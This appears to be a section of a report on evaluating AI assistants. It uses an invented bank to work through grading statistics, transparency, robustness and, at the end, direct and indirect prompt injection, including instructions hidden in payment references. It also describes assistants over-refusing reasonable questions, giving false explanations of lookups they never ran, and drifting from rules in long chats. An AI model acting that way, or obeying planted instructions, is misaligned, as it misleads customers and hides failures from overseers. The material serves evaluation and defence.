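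IMDA advises keeping scales simple, because people find it hard to apply fine distinctions consistently. Pass or fail is often enough, but it doesn't suit long answers that are partly right. Testers can instead break these into separate claims. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes this method in a test of Singapore Airlines' website assistant. A model split the assistant's answers and the reference answers into claims, and then a model compared the two sets.

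Suppose the bank's reference answer contains four claims, and the assistant makes five, of which three match. Its precision, the share of its claims that are right, is 3/5 or 60%. Its recall, the share of the reference claims that it included, is 3/4 or 75%. The F1 score combines the two by doubling their product and dividing by their sum, which gives about 67%. This score does not reflect which claim was missing, and Resaro lists weighting claims by importance as future work. In AI Verify Foundation's example of why importance matters, getting the number of polyps wrong can make a summary of a colonoscopy report useless, however good the rest is.

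### Checking human graders against each other

Even with written rules, two careful people will disagree about some answers. Suppose two graders independently mark the same 200 answers from the bank's assistant.

| | Grader B: fail | Grader B: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: fail | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Grader A: pass | 6 | 176 | 182 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

They agree on 188 answers, or 94%. That sounds excellent, but most answers are good, so two people who passed nearly everything without reading it would agree almost as often. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that takes this into account. Each grader fails 9% of answers and passes 91%. If they did so at random, they would agree on 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.91 = 83.6% of answers. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

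(0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The value here is respectable, but of the 24 answers that at least one grader failed, both failed only 12. Each grader reported a 9% failure rate, so a customer who saw only their totals would not know that they disagreed about which answers were wrong. The failure rate is 6% if both graders must reject an answer and 12% if one rejection is enough.

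The 12 answers the graders disagreed on are worth discussing one by one. If most are partial refusals, the rules need a line on how to grade them, and the graders should then grade a new batch. If the disagreements have no pattern, a third grader can settle them, and the evaluator should publish the level of agreement alongside the failure rate.

### Correcting a model grader's mistakes

People cannot read 100,000 answers, so testers often use another language model as the grader. In the Singapore pilot, testers used model graders and human reviewers on 13 or 14 of the 17 applications each. According to IMDA, simple rule-based checks cost little to run and are consistent, but they miss paraphrases. Model graders handle open-ended answers better but can give different verdicts between runs or favour longer answers. A grader may also be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the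 assistant. Leigh Bates of PwC raises this risk in AI Verify Foundation's report but says PwC has not observed it in its own assessments.

The remedy is calibration, in which people grade a sample of the same answers and the evaluator measures how often the model gets them right. Two numbers matter. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. With both in hand, the evaluator can correct the reported rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula published in 1978 for imperfect tests. They apply it to correct answers, and for failures it becomes:

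true failure rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity marks 5% of the bank's answers as failures. The corrected failure rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%.

When failures are rare, a grader that wrongly flags even a small share of good answers can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Of 1,000 answers, about 26 are real failures, and the grader catches 21 of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 974 good answers, which adds 29 false alarms. So more than half of the 50 "failures" the bank receives are fine, and five real ones are missing.

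The corrected rate is only as accurate as the calibration. It would be 1.3% if the true specificity were 96%, and 3.8% if it were 98%. To estimate specificity to within about one percentage point, people would have to check roughly 1,000 good answers. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a margin of error that includes the uncertainty from the calibration sample as well as from the test itself.

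The correction can also make the result less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when the grader is weak or testers reuse one calibration for several models. The formula's denominator, 0.77 for the bank's grader, measures the grader's quality. As it approaches zero, small errors in calibration turn into large errors in the result. On a set of difficult biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on this measure when marking one model's answers and only 0.09 when marking another's. Reusing one calibration can then make the better model look clearly worse. If the bank replaces its model, the evaluator should therefore recalibrate the grader before anyone announces an improvement.

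### What testers in Singapore could see

The Singapore pilot shows realistically how much of this work fits into a few weeks. Its organisers did not ask for access to the test results, so the pilot shows how people test but little about how well the products performed. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total. Participants in 13 of the 17 projects had trouble finding or creating relevant test data. Only five projects used ready-made benchmarks, while ten used simulated users and unusual situations.

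One of the largest tests was of a multinational insurer's public chatbot, which gives safe-driving advice from a document of about 200 pages. AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* describes how a testing firm, Verify AI, saw only the chatbot's final answers, without knowing which model it used, what its filters did or which passages its search had found. The firm had a model write questions from the document and sent the chatbot 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 that went beyond the document and 50,000 attacks. It checked citations with text-matching rules and judged almost everything else with model graders that it had calibrated against people.

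Reading the failures showed that many of the answers the accuracy score counted as errors were refusals to answer reasonable questions. A chatbot that gives dangerous driving advice and one that is too cautious could have the same accuracy score but need opposite repairs. Verify AI also found frequent hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the evidence, but had difficulty confirming them or finding their causes because it had no access to the search results, a problem that more test questions would not have solved.

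Changi General Hospital's application summarised medical reports and recommended how to monitor each patient. The testing firm Softserve could inspect the application's intermediate steps. The basic test compared the final output with a medical expert's version. Softserve also checked whether the model had extracted the right facts from the reports and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the medical guideline. Because the guideline works as a decision tree, ordinary code could run these extra checks without a model grader. Testers could then trace a wrong recommendation to a misread report or a misapplied guideline.

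The two projects seem to differ mostly because their testers had different access. The insurer's test produced far more answers, but the hospital's was better for finding what to repair. AI Verify Foundation's account of the insurer's chatbot calls for minimum transparency standards to make output-only audits practical. Such standards would probably have helped Verify AI more than a bigger budget. Verify AI spent less than £1,000 directly on models.

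### Turning the evidence into a verdict

Someone has to turn scores, conversations and interviews into a conclusion that a customer can use. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, openly relies on judgement to do this. Its *Independent reviews of the AI used by kids* lists 22 assessments of AI products. *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that its researchers write a test plan for each product, pose as teenagers with different personalities and often repeat a prompt several times. Where possible, they use accounts registered to minors, with the protections for young users switched on.

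The researchers rate the product against eight principles, including safety, responsible use of data and transparency. They also test for severe harms, such as encouraging self-harm, against stricter thresholds. A product currently has to detect at least 95% of clear statements that a user is in crisis. For the overall rating, they consider both how bad each harm would be and how likely it is. A severe harm gets the worst rating, "Unacceptable", even if it is "infrequent", while a negligible one rates no worse than "Low" however often it happens. The overall rating is not an average, so good marks for fairness cannot make up for failures in a crisis.

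That is a sensible way to keep a good average from hiding a dangerous failure. But the published method doesn't give percentages for words such as "infrequent" and "occasional", so two assessors with the same evidence could choose differently. For a significant harm, a difference of one step on that scale can change the rating from "High" to "Unacceptable". The institute that runs the assessments also takes money from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, though it says that companies cannot approve or edit its findings.

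The Carnegie Mellon University assurance framework, discussed in the first section, puts more weight on how people built the system. Kim and colleagues ask assessors to interview people in six roles, from senior leaders to end users and affected communities, about each stage of the system's life. Assessors also collect data, code and documentation, then fill in a maturity matrix, a table that describes four levels of practice from "lagging" to "industry-leading". They grade the process separately from its results. The lowest of the four final grades means that the assessors did not get enough access to judge, which is much more useful for a customer to know than a pass with hidden gaps.

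The researchers tried the framework on two systems, neither of them a chat assistant. In interviews with four people about a tool for tagging business documents, they learned that leaders had pushed for it largely to show that the company was doing something with AI, despite thin evidence that it would work. Seven interviews about a tool for allocating housing assistance included one with an end user who could not find out what effect the tool was having. Scored tests would probably have missed both problems. The researchers did not collect results such as performance data in either trial, so the half of the method that grades outcomes remains largely untried. One of six outside experts they consulted thought the framework was less applicable to general-purpose AI.

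In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which was open for comment until October 6. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The framework lets the organisation doing the evaluation choose what evidence to use. An assessment consists of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks related to whatever the organisation wants to measure. For the bank, the 300 recorded questions might be one Event and interviews with callers another, both providing data on whether Polish customers get the right fee.

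Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the draft's four stages:

1. Articulate and organize: the organisation states what it wants to learn.
2. Define and construct: it chooses measurements and builds the tests.
3. Apply and measure: it runs them.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: it works out what the results mean and whether they support the decision it has to make.

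Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the lack of a standard test list. The draft warns of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it, and recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation. But this flexibility has drawbacks for customers, because two banks could both follow the method and publish results that nobody can compare. A bank that chose easy objectives could also complete every stage and learn little.

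### When scores and experts disagree

Suppose the bank's assistant passes all 500 privacy questions in a scored test, but an expert gets a customer's address out of it in the sixth message of a long conversation. Both results can be correct, because the 500 questions were single messages. The evaluator should still count the leak as a failure, and write a new set of long conversations to find out how often it happens. The leak is the more important result, and averaging the two or calling the leak an outlier would discard it.

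If instead the score is bad and the experts think the answers look fine, evaluators should first check the grading. The rules may be wrong, for example by counting refusals as factual errors, or a model grader may be marking acceptable answers as failures. But if a second group of graders confirms the failures, evaluators should rely on the score to judge how common they are, since an expert who has had twenty pleasant conversations with the assistant has little basis for disputing a 9% failure rate.

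Interviews can also conflict with scores because they concern different times. The assistant may answer every question correctly today, but if interviews show that nobody at the bank is responsible for removing old fee schedules, its answers could become wrong when the fees next change. A report should include both findings and the date on which the score could stop being accurate.

An evaluator should decide how to handle such conflicts before seeing any results. Otherwise the bank, or an evaluator who hopes to work for it again, can give more weight to whichever evidence looks better.

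### Whether expert judgement can be reproduced

Critics object that expert judgement cannot be reproduced. If another expert would find different problems and give a different rating, the customer is relying on one person's opinion. Participants in the Singapore pilot wanted testing standards that would ensure "two testers = same outcome", as AI Verify Foundation put it. Some of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed also warned that assessors might judge inconsistently and that the resulting errors could be severe.

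Much of what an expert produces can be checked, though. A second tester can replay a saved conversation 20 times and count how often the leak recurs, even if nobody could repeat the hunch that led to it. Other specialists can regrade the answers an expert failed and dispute the expert's written reasons. Scored tests depend on judgement more than their precise scores suggest, because people choose the questions and write the grading rules. Their results can also be hard to reproduce, as testers found in three of the pilot's projects.

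The objection is stronger against overall ratings and against reports that an expert found nothing. A rating of "Moderate" combines many judgements that nobody can reproduce, and finding nothing may mean that the assistant is safe or that the expert looked in the wrong places. Having two teams work separately would help with both problems. Few obvious faults probably remain if the teams find the same ones, but many more are likely if their lists barely overlap.

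## Testing transparency

Transparency has several parts, and an assistant can do well on one and fail on another. The invented bank could publish forty pages about its assistant and still leave callers believing they are talking to a person. A single transparency score would hide that failure, so an evaluator should test four things and report each result separately.

| Subject | Expert method | Measure |
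|---|---|---|
| Publication: what the provider makes public about the assistant | Search the public documents for answers to questions a customer would ask | Share of the questions that the documents answer |
| Notice: what the assistant tells users about being an AI, its limits and handovers to staff | Use each channel as a new customer would | Share of conversations in which the notice appears before the first answer |
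| Citation support: whether the cited sources back up the answers | Read the cited pages alongside the answer | Share of citations that support their sentence |
| Self-description: whether the assistant's statements about its workings and data use are true | Compare them with settings, logs and interviews with staff | Share of the statements that match the records |

The catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues instead divides transparency by audience, with separate risk areas for users and affected people, for experts, and for auditability. This division is also useful, because a customer may not understand a document that satisfies an expert.

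Explainability differs from transparency in that it concerns whether people can understand why a system produced a particular output. A simple fee calculator could be fully explainable and still introduce itself to callers as "Anna from customer service". An assistant can also disclose that it is an AI and cite the right page even though nobody fully understands its underlying model.

Openness concerns whether outsiders can obtain the model itself. Many companies let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but publish little about how they made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Even complete openness would not help a bank's customers if the bank did not tell them it was using the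 model.

### What the provider publishes

An evaluator can start by listing what customers would want to know, such as which company supplies the model, how long the bank keeps conversations and what the assistant does badly. The evaluator then looks for answers on the bank's public pages and asks the bank for any that are missing. Common Sense Media formally requests information from a company before testing its product and finishes the assessment whether or not the company replies. If the evaluator finds answers to 18 of 24 questions on the bank's pages, the bank scores 75%. The evaluator should also list the six unanswered questions, because some matter more to customers than others. For example, customers need to know how long the bank keeps their data more than they need the product's history.

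The best-known transparency score covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most assistants. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average was about 41 points. IBM's 95 was the highest score in the Index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release.

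The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the drop probably overstates how much information companies withdrew, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Scores also depend on how much effort companies make. The average rose by nearly 10 points after companies saw their initial scores and could clarify or add to their disclosures.

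*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's website for the project, reports that the five open developers, which release their models' weights, scored higher on average than the eight closed ones. Three of the five open developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) still finished in the bottom half.

Most indicators record only whether a company has disclosed something, so a documentation score does not measure behaviour. For example, one indicator covers whether the developer has published a policy on keeping and deleting data. OpenAI earned that point in 2025 and Anthropic did not, but this does not show which of them deletes data sooner. The invented bank could earn the same point by publishing a 30-day policy while keeping phone transcripts for 90 days. The Index also grades only model developers, so a bank that buys from a high-scoring developer could still mislead callers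 with its own phone greeting.

### What the assistant tells its users

To test notice, the evaluator acts as a new customer in every channel and language, and first records what the assistant reveals without being asked. Suppose the evaluator starts 20 conversations in each of the bank's three languages through each of its three channels (app, website and phone), 180 in total. The assistant identifies itself as an AI before its first answer in 160 of them, or 89%. The 20 failures are all 20 of the Polish phone calls, a pattern that the overall rate doesn't show.

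A notice at the start that the assistant is an AI may not be enough, so the evaluator should also ask, well into a conversation, whether there is a person on the other end. The evaluator should try this in several tones, because an assistant instructed to sound warm might play along with a joke. To see whether the assistant admits its limits, the evaluator can ask about a card that the bank's documents do not cover and count how often the assistant makes up an answer. The evaluator should also test handovers in both directions, because customers who don't know that a member of staff has joined may say things meant only for a machine, and customers who don't know that the person has left may keep waiting for their help.

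In the European Union, part of this is a legal duty. Article 50 of the AI Act sets out four main requirements, with some exceptions, for instance for certain law-enforcement uses:

- The provider of an AI system that deals directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and attentive person.
- The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. This duty has a later start for systems that were already on the market.
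- An organisation that uses AI to recognise emotions or to sort people by biometric data must tell the people affected.
- An organisation that publishes deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. The same goes for AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

People must get this information in a clear, accessible form no later than their first contact with the system or the material. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) explains that the rule on published text took effect on 2 August 2026 and does not ban newsrooms from using AI.

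If the bank serves customers in the EU, the first requirement matters most. The bank bought its model, but it built the assistant and runs it under its own name, so it probably counts as the assistant's provider. Its Polish phone line would probably breach the rule unless the voice is so mechanical that callers would be unlikely to mistake it for a person. Lawyers would need to judge that, and they can use the evaluator's recordings as evidence. The rule on published text is unlikely to apply to a private conversation about fees. Article 50 does not require the bank to list the assistant's weaknesses, cite sources or offer a member of staff, so an assistant could comply fully and still do badly on most of the tests described here.

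### Whether the citations support the answers

A citation supports a sentence if someone who read only the cited passage would conclude that the sentence is true. Suppose 200 of the assistant's answers in the app contain 500 statements about fees, of which 440 carry one link each. Graders open every link and find that 374 support their statement. The evaluator can then calculate two figures:

- Share of citations that support their statement: 374 / 440 = 85%
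- Share of statements with a supporting citation: 374 / 500 ≈ 75%

Both figures are necessary because an assistant could improve the first by citing only when the source is easy to find. The 66 bad links should also be sorted by fault, because each fault needs a different repair. Perhaps 42 lead to a page on the right subject that does not give the fee, 9 to a page that contradicts the answer, and 15 to a page that no longer exists.

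A citation can support an inaccurate statement. If the assistant quotes last year's fee and links to last year's schedule, the citation supports the statement, but the customer still gets the wrong fee. Customers may not notice when an answer is wrong or when its citation doesn't support it. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

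One of the largest studies of how assistants use sources is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They asked 30 shared questions based on what audiences search for, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and did not try to provoke mistakes. In total, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them.

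The journalists marked a problem as significant if it could, for example, materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing.

| Assistant | Answers with a significant sourcing problem | Answers with a significant factual error |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 160 of 678 (24%) | 135 of 678 (20%) |
| Copilot | 104 of 675 (15%) | 124 of 675 (18%) |
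| Gemini | 483 of 675 (72%) | 94 of 675 (14%) |
| Perplexity | 101 of 681 (15%) | 111 of 681 (16%) |
| All four | 848 of 2,709 (31%) | 464 of 2,709 (17%) |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing problems, and the other three assistants have a combined rate of 18%. Gemini also had the fewest significant factual errors, so testers should not infer accuracy from sourcing quality, or the reverse.

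About 42% of Gemini's answers gave no direct link to a source. In 54%, it attributed information to a news organisation without a link that would let a reader confirm it. The test's wording may have contributed to this, because each question began with a request to use the participating broadcaster's sources where possible. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have claimed to follow this request without doing so. If so, the 72% figure is probably too high for questions as people normally ask them.

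The other assistants had subtler problems, such as what the Finnish broadcaster Yle called "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research but do not support the claims. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked why the Gulf of Mexico should become the Gulf of America, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three in its answer. The other six included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. A test that checks only the links inside sentences would miss those six pages, so evaluators should count unused sources separately.

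The EBU's sourcing figures give the share of answers with a significant sourcing problem, which includes having no direct source. They are not citation support rates, so Perplexity's 15% doesn't mean that 85% of its citations were sound.

The raters also had a stake in the outcome because they worked for broadcasters whose reputations suffer when an assistant misquotes them. Each broadcaster's project team rechecked the significant problems its journalists reported, which probably catches false alarms better than missed errors. Many broadcasters normally try to block assistants from reading their sites but lifted the blocks for the test, so everyday answers may draw on different sources.

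The figures are also old for products that change so quickly. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o at the time, and in the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% in its earlier study to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures the following summer, in a report on an EBU event in Geneva. The figures are good evidence of how sourcing fails, but they don't reliably show how often today's assistants get it wrong.

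### Checking claims against the records

Customers also ask the assistant about itself, for example whether staff can read a conversation or whether it remembers the last call. The model cannot inspect the bank's storage systems, so it answers from the system prompt, from documents that the search returns, or with whatever sounds plausible. Suppose the evaluator asks 60 such questions and the answers contain 150 statements. The bank's records confirm 120 of them (80%), contradict 12 (8%) and do not settle 18 (12%). The unsettled statements should be counted separately, because counting them as true would reward the bank for keeping poor records.

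The same method works for the bank's public claims. The table compares six of them with the bank's documents, the assistant's behaviour, and the settings or logs. All the results are invented.

| Public claim | Documents | Observed behaviour | Settings or logs | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We always tell you that you are talking to an AI" | Policy requires a notice in every channel | Notice in 160 of 180 conversations | Polish phone line plays a greeting recorded before the assistant existed | False for Polish callers |
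| "Every fee in the app links to its source" | Specification requires a link | Supporting link for 374 of 500 statements | Search index includes pages that the bank has removed | False |
| "You can speak to a person at any time" | Staff rota runs from 8 am to 8 pm | Reached staff in 40 of 40 attempts by day and 0 of 10 at night | Staff queue closes at 8 pm | False at night |
| "We delete conversations after 30 days" | Policy sets a limit of 30 days | Assistant repeats the policy | 30 days for written chats, 90 for phone transcripts | False for phone calls |
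| "The assistant cannot move money" | Design gives it read-only access | No transfer in 25 attempts | Lookup tool has no permission to make payments | Supported |
| "Nobody trains AI on your conversations" | Supplier's contract forbids it | Assistant repeats the claim | Training is off in the bank's account; supplier's systems not open to the evaluator | Supported at the bank; relies on the supplier's word |

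The best evidence differs from claim to claim. Conversations alone revealed that the Polish notice was missing, and the settings showed why. The assistant's behaviour is almost worthless as evidence about the deletion claim, because an assistant can repeat a policy that nobody follows. Even the setting shows only what should happen to the data. Finding out where the data actually goes is part of testing privacy.

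The evaluator should collect the claims from the bank's website, app and advertising instead of asking the bank for a list. The evaluator also should not turn the last column into a percentage, because the bank could improve its score by publishing a dozen trivial, easily proven claims without better informing customers about their phone transcripts.

### Honest ignorance, unreadable documents and plausible explanations

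Some answers pass one of the four tests and fail another. If a customer asks how the bank stores their conversation and the assistant truthfully replies that it doesn't know, the answer passes as self-description. It fails as notice unless the assistant also says where to find out, because the customer has learned nothing about their data. Evaluators should report false answers and unanswered questions separately, since an assistant that always claimed ignorance would never say anything false about the customer's data.

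The evaluator should then find out who does know. If the answer is in the bank's published policy, the document search or the system prompt needs fixing. If nobody at the bank can answer, the bank has a much bigger problem than the assistant's failure to answer. Wan and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a developer lacks information that another company holds, such as a cloud provider's energy use. They give the developer the point if it admits this and names the other company. A similar rule would suit assistants, with full credit for "I don't know" only if the assistant directs the user to someone who does.

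A disclosure can get full marks for publication if it contains every answer, even if nobody can understand it. The evaluator should therefore test whether customers learn anything from it. Suppose 50 customers read the bank's data page, another 50 do not, and the evaluator asks all 100 whether the bank keeps transcripts of phone calls. If 19 of the readers and 17 of the others answer correctly, the readers learned almost nothing from the page. It may still be useful to a regulator or a security specialist, so the bank should keep it and add a short version for customers. The evaluator should test the short version in the same way and check that it still includes the 90-day exception for phone calls.

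A fluent explanation that does not match how the assistant produced its answer is hard to detect. Suppose the assistant quotes the right fee and adds, "I checked the current fee schedule." If the logs show that the assistant ran no search and that the schedule was not in the text given to the model, the explanation is false even though the fee is correct. The evaluator can collect 50 answers in which the assistant says it looked something up and count how many of those lookups appear in the logs.

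Evaluators can test the reasons an assistant gives for its answers by experiment, since they cannot confirm them from logs. If the assistant says that a fee is high because the customer has a basic card, the evaluator can repeat the question from pairs of test accounts that differ only in card type. If the assistant quotes the same fee to both accounts in most pairs, although the schedule sets different fees, the card type probably was not the reason. If the quoted fee changes with the card, the evaluator can report that card type affected it, but not that the explanation is complete, because other details may also have influenced the answer.

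## Testing robustness

The invented bank's assistant should give the same fee when a customer asks about it twice in different words, and it should keep to its rules even if a fraudster tries twenty ways around them. People call both robustness, but an assistant can manage one without the other. An evaluator should therefore measure four properties and report each separately.

| Property | Test | Formula |
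|---|---|---|
| Same answer when someone harmlessly rewords a question | Ask every question as written and in other words | Share right when reworded ÷ share right as written |
| Same answer on repeated tries | Ask the identical question *k* times, each time in a new conversation | Questions answered correctly on all *k* tries ÷ questions asked |
| Stable conduct over long conversations | Ask the same question in a new conversation and late in a long one | Failure rate late − failure rate at the start |
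| Resistance to deliberate attack | Have testers try to make the assistant break a rule | Attacks that succeed within *k* attempts ÷ attacks tried |

Only resistance to attack assumes that somebody wants the assistant to fail. The other properties matter to ordinary customers on an ordinary day.

### Rewording the question

A rewording is harmless if the right answer stays the same, which can be hard to judge. For example, changing "abroad" to "in Spain" could change the answer if the bank charges a different fee within the European Union. Someone who knows the fee schedule should therefore check every new version before the test. Useful versions include those with spelling mistakes, Polish typed without its accents, or customers' everyday names for the bank's products.

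*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio in the table and caps it at 1. The researchers, at Princeton University, study AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. Suppose the bank's assistant answers 291 of 300 fee questions correctly as written (97%) and 276 correctly when reworded (92%). The ratio is 0.92 / 0.97, or about 0.95.

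The ratio can miss questions whose result depends on the wording. If the assistant gets 291 of 300 questions right in each version but misses a different nine each time, the ratio is a perfect 1, even though the wording decided the result for 18 questions. The evaluator should also report how many questions the assistant got right in both versions, in this case 282, or 94%.

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to US government guidance on benchmarks, Princeton researchers reported that agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as a tool that timed out, but had trouble with trivial changes in wording. In a deployed assistant, the cause may be the document search rather than the model. If a customer writes "hole in the wall" and the fee schedule uses "cash machine", the search may return the wrong page. A component test of the search would show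 this.

### Repeating the question

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. If each try is independent and has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance of five correct answers in a row is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, and the chance of twenty in a row is about 67%.

It is a strong assumption that an assistant's errors are independent each time it answers the same question. Suppose a bank tests two assistants that each answer correctly 98% of the time. The first always gets the same two questions in a hundred wrong, so it also answers 98% of questions correctly five times in a row, and the bank can find and fix those two. The second fails at random on any question, so it answers only about 90% correctly five times in a row, and nobody can predict which customer will be told the wrong fee. Testers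 can't distinguish the two assistants by asking each question once.

An evaluator who asks each question a few more than *k* times can estimate the chance of *k* correct answers in a row without assuming that all questions are equally hard. Suppose *k* is four, and the evaluator asks one question six times and gets five right answers. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six tries, and 5 of them contain no mistake, so the estimate for that question is 5/15, or 33%. The evaluator averages these estimates over all the questions. Each try needs a new conversation and an account with no stored memory of earlier ones, because otherwise the assistant may repeat what it said before.

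Rabanser and colleagues also measure consistency separately from correctness. For each task, they take the share of successful tries, *p*, and calculate (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five tries scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because its results are perfectly consistent. A bank that advertised only this score could therefore mislead customers, since an assistant that always quotes the wrong fee would score 1.

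The Princeton team tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that over two years of model releases, accuracy rose but reliability improved only slightly. Their overall reliability score also covers factors such as how much an agent's costs vary and whether its stated confidence matches its results, so a nearly flat score doesn't prove that answers to repeated questions barely became more consistent. The team advises that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough if a person checks its work, but not if it acts alone. The bank's assistant acts alone, since nobody checks its answers before customers receive them.

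### Sixteen correct answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models answer when questions are both repeated and slightly changed. The researchers, from Google, wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in all, that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

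The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models grew under the stricter rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

The results also show that simple multiplication can give a rate far from the true one. The third column of this table raises the single-try rate to the fourth power, which assumes that tries are independent and questions are equally hard.

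| Model | Right on one try | Four in a row, by multiplication | Four in a row, measured | All 16 right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 83.5% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 76.1% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 22.3% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Every model got four answers in a row right more often than multiplying its accuracy on single answers would predict, because its mistakes clustered on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely got a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on 16 answers came from questions that a model missed on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. When a leading model failed a family, it most often had trouble with only one of the four questions.

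The 86% figure is a poor guide to the bank's assistant. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and they tested models without system prompts or tools. Some variants changed a detail that altered the right answer, so the test is harder than one that only rewords questions.

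People are also an imperfect standard. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, and the study did not test whether the same person would be right 16 times in a row. The method is still worth using. The bank's evaluator could write 100 families of four fee questions, ask each question six times and report the same two numbers.

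### Long conversations

Kelly and colleagues asked one question per conversation, so their results cannot show whether a model's behaviour changes as a conversation goes on. It might, because the bank's standing instructions become a smaller part of the text the model reads as messages accumulate. For example, an assistant that declines to recommend investments at the start could recommend them after a long, friendly chat about savings.

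To measure this, the evaluator can write 100 realistic conversations of 20 messages, each ending with a request that the assistant should decline, and also send the same 100 requests in new conversations. If the assistant breaks the rule in 2 of the new conversations and 11 of the long ones, its failure rate has drifted by 9 percentage points. The requests have to be identical because customers tend to ask harder things later in a conversation, which could by itself raise the failure rate.

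Another common measure, the share of conversations with no failures, can look like evidence of drift when there is none. An assistant with a steady, independent 1% chance of failing on each message would get through 20 messages without a failure only 82% of the time. This measure helps estimate how many customers will encounter a failure, but it does not show that the assistant gets worse.

Attackers can also use long conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from Cisco, compared attacks made in one message with attacks spread over several. The two tests ranked the models differently and exposed different failures, so a good result against single messages is weak evidence that a model will resist a persistent attacker. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about attacks, but an evaluator can easily repeat the comparison on any assistant.

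### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions and indirect when the attacker hides them in material the assistant reads while working for someone else. NIST calls the indirect form agent hijacking. Strangers cannot easily edit the bank's fee schedule, but anyone who sends a customer money can write the payment reference, which the lookup tool returns with the transaction.

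Direct and indirect injection need different tests. For direct injection, the tester acts as the attacker and tries to make the assistant break a rule. For indirect injection, the tester plants an instruction in a test account, then asks an ordinary question as the innocent customer. The attacker might want to steal data or have the assistant give the customer false advice.

The evaluator should record both whether the assistant followed the planted instruction and whether it answered the customer's question. An assistant that stops working whenever its input contains suspicious text has resisted the attack, but attackers can easily disable it by planting such text.

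To detect a successful attack, the evaluator needs the record of which tools the assistant used as well as its answers, because the assistant may do what the attacker wanted and then give the customer a normal-looking reply.

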